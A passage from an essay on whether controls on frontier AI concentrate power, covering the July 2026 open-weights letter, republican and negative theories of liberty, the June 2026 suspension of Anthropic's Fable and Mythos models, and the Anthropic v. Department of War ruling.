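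Concentration of power could also limit researchers' access to frontier AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that scientists should be able to reach the frontier "without joining a handful of private companies". He admits that even a well-funded public effort would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will push researchers toward ideas that those laboratories overlook.

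### Power in the state and in one country

Coin Center worries more about governments. It sees open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as part of one fight over whether a lawful technology may exist without a "government-accessible chokepoint". A hosted model is such a chokepoint because a government can order the provider to refuse certain users or shut the model down, whereas no one can do either to a model that thousands of people have already copied.

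Coin Center accepts that open models will help criminals as well as dissidents. It argues that people are fallible, so "concentrated power is even more dangerous than a handful of criminal syndicates". It wants the law to punish bad conduct and leave everyone's tools alone, which is close to what the National Research Council's committee preferred for encryption. Whether this is enough for AI depends on how much harm a criminal could do before being caught. In its comparison, Coin Center assumes this is roughly as much as a crime syndicate can do now.

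People outside the United States also worry that one country will have power over the rest. In June, an American order led Anthropic to suspend its Mythos model. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the order had raised concerns about "one government's ability to unilaterally cut off technology used by others". Coin Center, which would prefer not to have a kill switch, reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, then told American diplomats to play down fears of AI "kill switches".

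Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, presents openness as "a path to long-term independence" and as a way to give people more agency over AI. Independence here could mean freedom from a foreign government or from a company.

A remedy for one of these fears can make another worse. Someone who fears companies may want a regulator that can license them or stop a release, but this gives the state a say in who gets AI. Someone who fears the state may prefer to leave those decisions to companies, which then choose their own users and answer to no voters. Governments that don't want to depend on American firms can pay for their own models. Chatham House mentions such plans in France and the EU, and a British proposal for a "BritGPT". These would reduce American power, but a government that owns the main model its citizens use could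 also control the model's answers.

Open-weight models seem to avoid the problem because neither companies nor governments can switch them off. This helps explain why people with such different fears all support them. But published weights protect people from a provider only up to the capability of the best published model, and only if they can get the computers to run it. The weights are also equally available to an authoritarian government.

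An open-weight model can also carry its maker's influence. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), the ACLU analyst Stanley argues that open research lowers the chance that "any one company or nation" will dominate AI. He also reports that users found that DeepSeek's Chinese models censored topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The search company Perplexity trained a new version of one model to remove the censorship, which outsiders could not have attempted with a closed model. Stanley is not sure how thorough such repairs can be, especially if a developer left the forbidden material out of the original training data.

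### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The argument became central to American AI policy in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Trump administration officials looked for ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models, including cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively required Americans to get a license to use their technology. The industry responded with a letter about open weights four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push for a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

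Twenty-five companies and organizations initially signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The three leading American developers of closed models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were not among them. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, listed in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic had still not signed.

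The signers argued that open weights strengthen competition, which keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Customers who can run a model themselves don't get locked into one provider. The signers also argued that closed models are a safety risk, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and because relying on a few of them means a single failure can do great damage. They admitted that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders need models as good as the attackers', and they asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions".

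The letter's signers made a business version of the concentration argument. They wrote about customers, competition and American leadership, and never used the words "liberty", "freedom" or "privacy". At most, they gave reasons to think that restrictions would increase the economic power of a few providers. A civil libertarian who relies on the letter has to argue separately that this would reduce freedom.

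Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. He also agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, give customers more control and help competition, at least for some uses.

Amodei did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signers had claimed less than this suggests, writing only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But Amodei raised a serious concern that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defense such as a vaccination campaign would take years. He wanted testing to settle such questions before release.

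Amodei proposed three measures in place of a ban:

- Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
- Crack down on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones.

Amodei's main reason for the first two was also a fear of concentrated power. He worried that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build better AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He feared a few authoritarian states more than the few closed providers that worried the signers. The concentration argument can therefore also support controls. Someone who accepts the third and fourth premises, and thinks the Chinese government is the most dangerous holder of power,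 has a reason to support limits on chips.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, which published the piece, accused Amodei of opposing a ban on open-weight models while asking the government to outlaw whatever makes them good. He asked why Amodei, if he believed in testing, also wanted a crackdown on distillation, since tests would find a dangerous capability however the developer had obtained it. Masnick concluded that the crackdown would do nothing for safety and would only hurt cheaper competitors.

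This misses Amodei's stated purpose, which was to slow the Chinese state. No American test would catch a model that a Chinese company had trained in secret for the army. But Masnick is right that the measure would also protect American companies from cheaper rivals.

In Techdirt, Masnick makes a better point about mandatory testing. He thinks safety testing is important but warns that a legal requirement can become an expensive routine that only the largest companies can manage. Amodei's exemption for weaker models would solve this problem for most startups and universities, but not for a startup about to catch up with the leaders, which could do more than most to spread power.

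The federal government had not banned open-weight models by late November. On August 4 the White House gave the main AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. It covered only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), though officials might review open-weight models later if they became much more capable. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that the administration was also considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. A disclosure rule would avoid new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

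### What the commercial interests prove

Almost everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Dell sells servers, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Cheap models help all these businesses by increasing demand for computing. Venture capital firms back startups that want to pay less for AI.

The closed laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by contrast, would gain most from a crackdown, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Anthropic had been valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Free models of similar quality would threaten its prices.

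A financial interest in the outcome doesn't make either side wrong. Nvidia's profits don't determine whether licensing would exclude small developers, and Anthropic's don't determine whether a model could help someone make a virus. The software companies that fought the encryption controls wanted export sales, but cryptographers were still right that a store of everyone's keys would attract thieves. Rejecting arguments because of who profits from them would mean dismissing both Nvidia's case and Anthropic's without learning anything about open weights.

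Financial interest matters more when outsiders can't check a claim themselves. If a laboratory warns about the abilities of a model it hasn't released, its stake is a good reason to want independent tests. Financial interest also matters to the charge of regulatory capture, which is partly a claim about motives. But a company can profit from a good rule, so a critic still has to show that the rule would burden rivals more than it protects the public.

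A statement is somewhat stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's own interest. Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, and he opposed it. The signatures of OpenAI and Google are weaker evidence because both companies signed after people began commenting on their absence, and the letter did not commit them to publishing any model weights.

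Some critics on the left think both camps avoid the question of ownership. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, compares the letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from late July in which more than 1,300 people, many of them employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. Scott expects both proposals to end with AI throughout society and a few companies owning the most powerful systems. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks open weights are enough, because downloading a model does not give anyone a share in the data centers or chip factories needed to make the next one.

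Open models also depend on powerful backers. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that Huang, the letter's most prominent champion, stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. Within a week, the Financial Times suggested that his departure could weaken open models and strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

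## From an individual's right to a claim about who holds power

Critics of AI controls object to a company or ministry having the power to withhold a model, even if it never does, much as critics of Clipper objected to the government keeping a key, even if nobody ever used it. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether an unused power takes away anyone's freedom, and the answer affects how much both groups of critics have to prove.

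### Non-interference and non-domination

On one familiar view, freedom is the absence of interference. Berlin (1959), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, wrote that a person is normally said to be free to the degree that "no man or body of men interferes with" their activity. He called this negative liberty, to distinguish it from positive liberty, which is roughly self-mastery. Someone who has the key to your door does not reduce your negative liberty unless they lock you in.

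The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner think it does make a difference. They revived an idea of freedom that dates from the Roman republic, so philosophers call them republicans, a label unrelated to the American party. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books, Skinner praised Berlin for separating negative from positive liberty but thought there was a third kind. For the Romans, a slave was unfree because his choices depended on his master's will, however much latitude the master gave him.

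Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes interference from domination. Someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it to you, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates you in that choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire employees for speaking about the government but lets them say what they like at election time, so they have latitude only by the employer's permission.

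Pettit is mainly concerned with such power when it affects basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as communicating, moving house and making contracts. New technology can change which choices count. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Laws provide most of this protection, though the threat of disgrace is sometimes enough.

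### A master, an escrow agency and a gatekeeper

Suppose a kindly master lets his slave do as she pleases and never interferes. The simplest reading of Berlin's definition implies that she is free, which is hard to believe. Pettit would call her unfree because she depends on the master's continued goodwill. He makes the same point about Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give her husband, Torvald, power over her, and he would still have that power even if he were entirely well disposed and regretted having it.

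If an honest escrow agency holds everybody's keys but has never decrypted a message without a warrant, it has left most people alone. What would count as interference here is less obvious, because secretly reading a message doesn't stop anyone from sending it. Pettit's definition still seems to cover secret reading, since it replaces the option of talking privately with the option of being overheard, and hides the change.

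Whether the agency dominates its users depends on why it has behaved well. If its staff are decent people and nothing else restrains them, the users are in the slave's position. But if a court has to approve each request, and outsiders can inspect the records and punish abuses, the agency can't read messages at will. A republican could therefore accept some kinds of escrow. Denning was relying on safeguards like these, and Zimmermann doubted that they would outlast the next change of government. They disagreed about whether the checks were strong enough, and someone who accepts Pettit's argument could side with either of them.

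The third case is a company that controls the only first-rate AI model and has never refused anyone, so no customer has suffered interference so far. For Pettit, whether the company dominates its customers would depend on what it could do to them and what would stop it. The company has little power over anyone's basic liberties if several rivals offer nearly the same thing, or if people use the model only for minor tasks such as writing party invitations. But if people can't do their jobs without the model, and the company can close their accounts without giving a reason, it dominates them as soon as they depend on it.

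A gatekeeper can also interfere without refusing anyone. In *Automatic Authorities*, the political philosopher Lazar (2024) gives that name to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options are. A company's model could answer everybody but slant its answers on some subjects. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so the absence of refusals is little evidence that the company isn't interfering.

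Slanted answers are also hard to detect. An auditor can count how often an escrow agency releases a key, but showing that a model subtly favors one side takes much more work. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Lazar argues in another paper that people must be able to know about and challenge governing power, and he worries that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. If he is right, an AI gatekeeper may be harder to keep in check than an escrow agency.

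A company also may not be much like a master. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks people object to slavery because it makes one person another's inferior. In his view a company can't be anyone's superior, because it makes no sense to rank a person below an organization. He also thinks unequal power is less objectionable when people can easily escape it or when it covers only a small part of their lives. If Kolodny is right, we can learn little about AI subscriptions from the example of slavery.

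Pettit replies that slaves complain above all of being vulnerable to the master's power, and that organizations can have such power too. This seems right, since a town's only employer can frighten people who have never thought of themselves as its inferiors. But Kolodny's point about escape should also matter to republicans.

### Carter and Kramer on probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend negative liberty, think republicans have been attacking a crude version of it. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, measures a person's freedom by the combinations of things she can do, together or one after another. A slave may be able to insult her master today or walk to market tomorrow, but if he would lock her up for the insult, she can't do both. Anyone who has to flatter a powerful person or keep out of his way has therefore already lost some freedom, even if he never interferes.

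Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain that if freedom is non-interference, possible interference also reduces a person's freedom, in proportion to how likely it would be if the person tried to act. A master's mood can change, and a new master can replace him, so even a slave whose master does not interfere is less free than someone without a master. Jonah Goldwater, another defender of non-interference, goes further and argues that the usual examples of domination without interference do involve actual interference.

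The two theories disagree about a powerful person who is almost certain never to interfere. Kramer imagines a recluse who is strong enough to oppress his neighbors but firmly disinclined to do so, and whose neighbors don't change their behavior to suit him. Kramer thinks republicans must say that the recluse has severely curtailed his neighbors' freedom, which he finds perverse. Republicans do insist that someone who could interfere at will dominates you, however unlikely he is to do it. But in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) deny that they ignore probability altogether, since they want laws and institutions to make it as likely as possible that people have real protection.

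Kramer's recluse is a good objection to the theory, but few AI providers resemble him. A company can get new owners or run short of money, and a government can pressure it. A small yearly risk also adds up. If a provider has a 1 percent chance of abusing its position each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one abuse in 30 years is about 26 percent.

A defender of negative liberty can therefore make the concentration argument too. Carter and Shnayderman quote Kramer as saying that the best way to make the use of oppressive powers less likely is typically to keep anyone from accumulating them. But this reason for caution depends on how likely those powers are to be used. *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter 2008) asks whether domination and unfreedom are the same thing or merely tend to occur together. If they merely tend to occur together, a critic has to show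 that a particular AI control makes interference more likely, and by how much, not just that a few companies hold the best models.

### Simpson's coalitions and the republican reply

Simpson (2017) raises a more radical objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere alone, though any two can together. If one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help, the slave depends on both of them, since either could decide to help. Even if all three are benevolent, Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because he does what he wants only with their joint permission.

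Simpson gives the story a real setting, in which a Dalit, a member of the castes once known as untouchable, draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. He is strong enough to fight off one attacker but not two. Suppose the villagers have all come to reject the caste system. They could still attack him, and only their consciences stop them. Republicans say that a master's conscience doesn't make his slave free, so Simpson asks why the villagers' consciences should make the Dalit free.

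Everybody lives among people who could gang up on them, so on this reasoning nobody is ever free. Republicans can't easily deny that scattered individuals have power together, because they count on citizens to join in resisting a government that turns abusive. Simpson argues that if citizens have that power over a government, they also have it over any one of their neighbors. He concludes that people must always depend to some extent on each other's virtue, and that a sensible idea of freedom has to allow for this.

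Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Any two people living nearby could overpower her, and some of them may want to. But two would-be muggers can't act together until they have a plan and each knows the other is willing, and in a fairly healthy society even asking someone to join in is risky. So the two might become dangerous together, but they don't yet have power over her.

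When a Black customer walked into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, every white customer knew that the others would help throw him out. The white customers could act together whenever they liked, so they dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a "capable team". Citizens may be a capable team against an abusive government without being one against a neighbor, because the habits that help them resist abuse would also lead them to oppose a mob.

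This is a good reply to the claim that domination is everywhere, but Lovett and Pettit admit that Simpson's slave may have good reason to fear three masters who could easily start cooperating. They attribute his fear to the probability that the masters will gain a power they don't have yet. Pettit later distinguished domination, where someone can interfere with you now, from the risk of domination, where someone may one day be able to. Republicans weigh that risk by its likelihood, much as Carter and Kramer would.

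The same reasoning applies to Clipper's divided keys, which protected users much better against rogue employees than against the government. A corrupt clerk at NIST who wanted to read someone's calls would have needed an accomplice at the Treasury, and looking for one would have been risky. But both offices belonged to the executive branch and already had a procedure for combining their key components. A president who could get both to obey could have used that procedure to read users' calls.

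Several competing AI companies are a little like the three masters. No single company can shut a customer out of good AI if the others will take her money, although all of them together could. She has little to worry about while each company makes its own decisions. If the companies start sharing a list of banned users, or a government can give all of them the same order, they become much more like the customers in the café.

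The distinction between present and possible power matters more for the concentration argument than for the privacy argument. An escrow agency that holds the keys already has power, as does a provider that can close your account. But when Howard warned that the groups with full access to AI could become more powerful than any state, he was describing a power that nobody had. Even a committed republican has to treat that warning as a forecast and judge how likely it is.

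### Who is wronged, and how directly

A Clipper user could object that the government held her key, and her complaint was just as strong even though thousands of others shared it. Some people have similar individual complaints about AI controls, such as a researcher who can't get a model she needs. But critics who argue that the controls concentrate power usually mean that everyone is worse off, including people on the approved list who have all the access they want and people who have never used AI.

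American federal courts generally require a plaintiff to have a particular injury, so a complaint that everybody shares usually has to go to Congress or a regulator. This changes where people make the argument but doesn't weaken it. No individual has a right to a competitive oil industry, but Americans still had good reasons to break up Standard Oil. They could do that in court only because Congress had already passed an antitrust law.

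The length of the argument is a more serious problem. Escrow gives an agency the ability to read messages, which is what its critics object to, whereas most AI controls threaten liberty only if the first four premises of the concentration argument all hold. If a critic is 80 percent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, she should be only about 41 percent sure of all four. The 80 percent figure is invented, but an argument with this many steps can be doubtful even when each step looks likely, and taking it to Congress doesn't change that.

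The argument against some AI controls needs fewer steps because the control itself concentrates power. If officials can decide case by case who gets a model, every applicant depends on their will from the day the rule takes effect. Howard had this worry about a licensing board. Kramer quotes Skinner's view that if your government has discretionary powers outside the law, "you will already be living as a slave". That is much too strong for a delayed software license, but it points to a useful distinction between an official who applies a published standard and has to give reasons that a court can review, and one who approves or refuses at will.

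On this view, both how officials decide and how many people they exclude matter. Congress could write Amodei's proposed testing requirement as a fixed standard with a right of appeal, or it could let an agency block any model that worried it. Critics would have a much more direct complaint against the second version, even if the agency never blocked anything, and they could make that complaint without predicting what AI will be able to do in ten years.

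The arguments also differ in how certain their facts are. Critics of escrow could read in the government's plans who would hold the keys, though they had to guess how often someone would steal or misuse them. Critics of AI controls have to guess more, above all about who would have had capable models without the control. Relying on guesses is less of a problem in politics than in a lawsuit, because a legislature can act on a reasonable forecast and correct itself later, but it is a weakness in both because the forecast could be wrong.

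### Being left alone and having access

Zimmermann wanted the government to stay out of the way. People already had computers and could copy PGP from one another, so they only needed to be left alone. But many people who want access to AI need a company to run the model, pay for the chips and take them on as customers.

Kramer's theory helps to separate these complaints. He can't run a mile in less than three minutes, but he calls himself unable to do it rather than unfree, because no other person is preventing him. By the same reasoning, someone who lacks the skill to train a frontier model is merely unable to train one, while someone is unfree to download a model if the police would stop them. Lack of money is harder to classify, and philosophers disagree about whether poverty makes people unfree or only unable.

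A ban on publishing model weights would stop a willing developer from giving them to a willing user. The user could make the traditional civil-liberties objection, a demand to be left alone. The same objection applies to an order that forbids a company to serve customers it wants to serve, such as the one that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026. A person whom the company itself turns away needs a different argument, because she is claiming a right to its help.

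Courts used to restraining governments may have little to offer her. Legislatures can do more, and have long required railroads and telephone companies to serve the public on fair terms. Republican theorists accept this kind of intervention. Pettit wants the state to limit the power of employers and corporations, and to give resources to people who need them to exercise their basic liberties. The change from a claim to be left alone to a claim to have access therefore moves the argument into politics, where it may succeed.

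Treating the objection as a claim about power also opens up other remedies. If the trouble is that a company can refuse people at will, a law could require it to give reasons, hear appeals and serve everyone who meets published conditions, while letting it keep the weights private. Someone who wants open weights has to explain why such a law wouldn't be enough. Coin Center would presumably answer that the government is one of the powers to fear, and that the law would still leave the company in control of access. That answer is reasonable, but its strength depends on how far one trusts the state.

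### Liberty on both sides

Supporters of escrow mostly weighed public safety against privacy. They could point out that Clipper would have kept out thieves and foreign spies, but encryption could do that without a spare key held in escrow. Someone who cared most about private conversation had little reason to choose escrow.

Someone who cares most about preventing domination still faces a hard choice about AI. Lovett and Pettit hold that an armed mugger who meets you alone in a park dominates you, even though his power lasts only a few minutes. A criminal whose AI model can break into a hospital's computers could have the same kind of power over its patients. Publishing the weights of such a model would take power from one company but might give a different power to thousands of strangers. Amodei's case for limiting chip exports also rested on a fear of someone else's power.

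Defenders of negative liberty face the same choice. Goldwater describes government regulation as interference that can protect people from worse interference. An AI control could do the same, or it could do more harm than it prevents, so people have to compare the two amounts.

Relying on a claim about who holds power, rather than on an individual's right, weakens the concentration argument more than its move from the courts to politics does. An opponent of key escrow could say that people have a right to talk in private even if the police would catch more criminals by listening. An opponent of AI controls can't set aside the other side's concerns in the same way, because some of them are also about people falling under someone else's power. She can still win, but she has to show that her way of distributing AI would leave people less exposed to that power than the control would.

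## Government control of access to frontier models in 2026

The first premise of the concentration argument is that AI controls narrow who may use the most capable AI. This is usually hard to test because nobody can see what would have happened without the control. In June 2026, however, the US government cut off access to a frontier model that the public had been using for three days. It then allowed selected American institutions to use a more capable model, and lifted the restrictions by the end of the month.

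### The June order and the directive to Anthropic

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, after months of debate within his administration. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, had 60 days to design the arrangement. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, they also had to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be before the arrangement covered it. The order prohibited mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting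 Frontier AI Models*, so on paper developers could decline to take part.

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Fable is a limited version of Mythos, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable to the public but kept Mythos mostly for organizations it had vetted, because it feared hackers would misuse the stronger model.

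On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department invoked its export-control powers in a letter to Anthropic. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had helped create the models, as Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted (Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). Anthropic had no quick way to check every customer's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

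Export laws govern transfers of sensitive technology, but Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department was now applying them to the mere use of a model. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 did not restrict such use, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule, partly because it burdened American companies. Thirteen months after abandoning it, the Trump administration cut off customers' access to a product that the rule would have allowed them to use.

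Later in June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of more than 100 American institutions. OpenAI, meanwhile, gave its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, 18 days after imposing them.

### The administration's reasons and the objections

Anthropic believed officials were worried about a jailbreak that could let people use Fable to find weaknesses in software. The company called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Froman mentions two other explanations circulating at the time. One was that Anthropic had given a South Korean phone company access to strong versions of the model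 without first asking the White House. The other was that the administration was escalating an older quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

A jailbreak would have been a defensible reason to act. Anthropic had put limits on Fable so that it could offer the model to the public. If users could get past those limits, they might have something close to a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release. Officials could also argue that attackers would exploit the jailbreak before a public consultation ended, and that publishing its details would teach people how to use it.

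These are good arguments for a fast, temporary order, but they don't explain why officials would keep the details from Anthropic, which needed them to fix the fault. A ban on foreigners also didn't fit the danger well, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. The mismatch probably arose because officials used export law, which is mostly about keeping technology from foreigners. Froman points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so a government that wants to stop a model has to stretch laws written for other purposes.

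The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had fought the encryption controls, objected on June 18. It argued that the ability to find weaknesses in software was hardly new in language models, and that other companies' models had similar abilities but faced only the voluntary scheme. It also cited an open letter from security experts who warned that the ban kept the best tools from people trying to repair software before attackers could exploit it. EFF accepted that the risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited regulation, but wanted the rules to be "rational and evenhanded".

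If other models were as dangerous, the government could have treated companies equally by restricting all the models. It took a step in that direction within days. On June 26, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the government had apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. This makes it less likely that the June controls were only a way to punish Anthropic. It also supports Ball's complaint, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that a supposedly voluntary testing program had become an involuntary licensing system. He added that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license.

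In a statement quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company and the administration agreed that some models should not be released to the public, but disagreed about who should decide and how.

### How far the controls concentrated capability

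Fable is unusually good evidence for the first premise. It was publicly available on the morning of June 12, and a day later every customer had lost access. Neither the cost of running the model nor the company's plans for selling it changed in that time, so the directive alone explains the loss of access.

Mythos is weaker evidence because Anthropic had already kept it from the public. On June 12 the government took over the company's role of deciding which organizations could have it. It is hard to say how much the government's request affected the release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI might have chosen a gradual release anyway, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019.

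For a few days, about 100 institutions had Mythos, about 20 organizations had GPT-5.6, and everybody else had neither. This fits the second premise, that controls leave the best AI with a few users. But the privileged users were not far ahead. Other strong American models stayed on sale throughout, and Froman describes the open models available abroad, most of them Chinese, as a step behind the frontier. A bank with early access to Mythos could benefit from repairing its software sooner than its rivals, but 18 days is too short to show whether prolonged exclusive access would give it power over anyone.

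The episode is much better evidence of the government's own power. Froman compares American control over frontier models to China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. He thinks companies outside the United States must now choose between models they could lose at any time and weaker or riskier ones that the US government cannot switch off.

The government kept this power after it lifted the controls. A hospital in Lyon that resumed using Fable in July had the same access as before the directive, but its staff now knew that an American official could end it without warning. Pettit would say that the official dominates the hospital if its staff can't do without the model and nothing effectively restrains the official. Carter and Kramer would also say that the hospital was less free than it had seemed in early June, because another interruption had become more likely,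 or at least the staff had better reason to expect one. American developers are in a similar position. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice.

### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the administration was over its contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed many military uses but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

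According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might expose government systems to threats such as spying or sabotage. He warned that he might instead force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3.

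The Pentagon was also making a kind of argument about concentration of power. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and voters have good reason not to want a private company deciding how their army fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, later defended this view, arguing that the military faces serious uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). But the Pentagon could have avoided such a veto by buying from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch, so telling contractors to avoid Anthropic in their civilian business did nothing more to free the army from Anthropic's terms.

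Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that they were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond first. Anthropic won on nearly everything, but Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

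The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Its main technical claim was that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it, but the government had largely dropped this claim by August. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust, which the memo's author blamed largely on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation became final, the same official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin thought that nobody would write this to a company he suspected of sabotage.

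Several groups from the crypto wars sided with Anthropic. EFF joined a brief with the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which defends free speech. The American Civil Liberties Union filed another with the Center for Democracy and Technology, where Jerry Berman worked when he testified against the encryption controls. *Anthropic v. Department of War* (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) sets out Cato's argument that Claude's answers depend on editorial choices by Anthropic's staff, much as a newspaper's contents depend on its editors. On this view, the Pentagon was punishing the company for refusing to change its speech.

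Lin ruled on the narrower ground that Anthropic's public statements were protected. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) acknowledges that it remains an open question whether a company's limits on the use of its model are themselves speech. EFF welcomed the ruling but was unhappy that Americans' privacy should depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. It wanted Congress to limit government surveillance by law. This is a fair criticism of both sides, since a company that refuses to help with surveillance can later change its mind.

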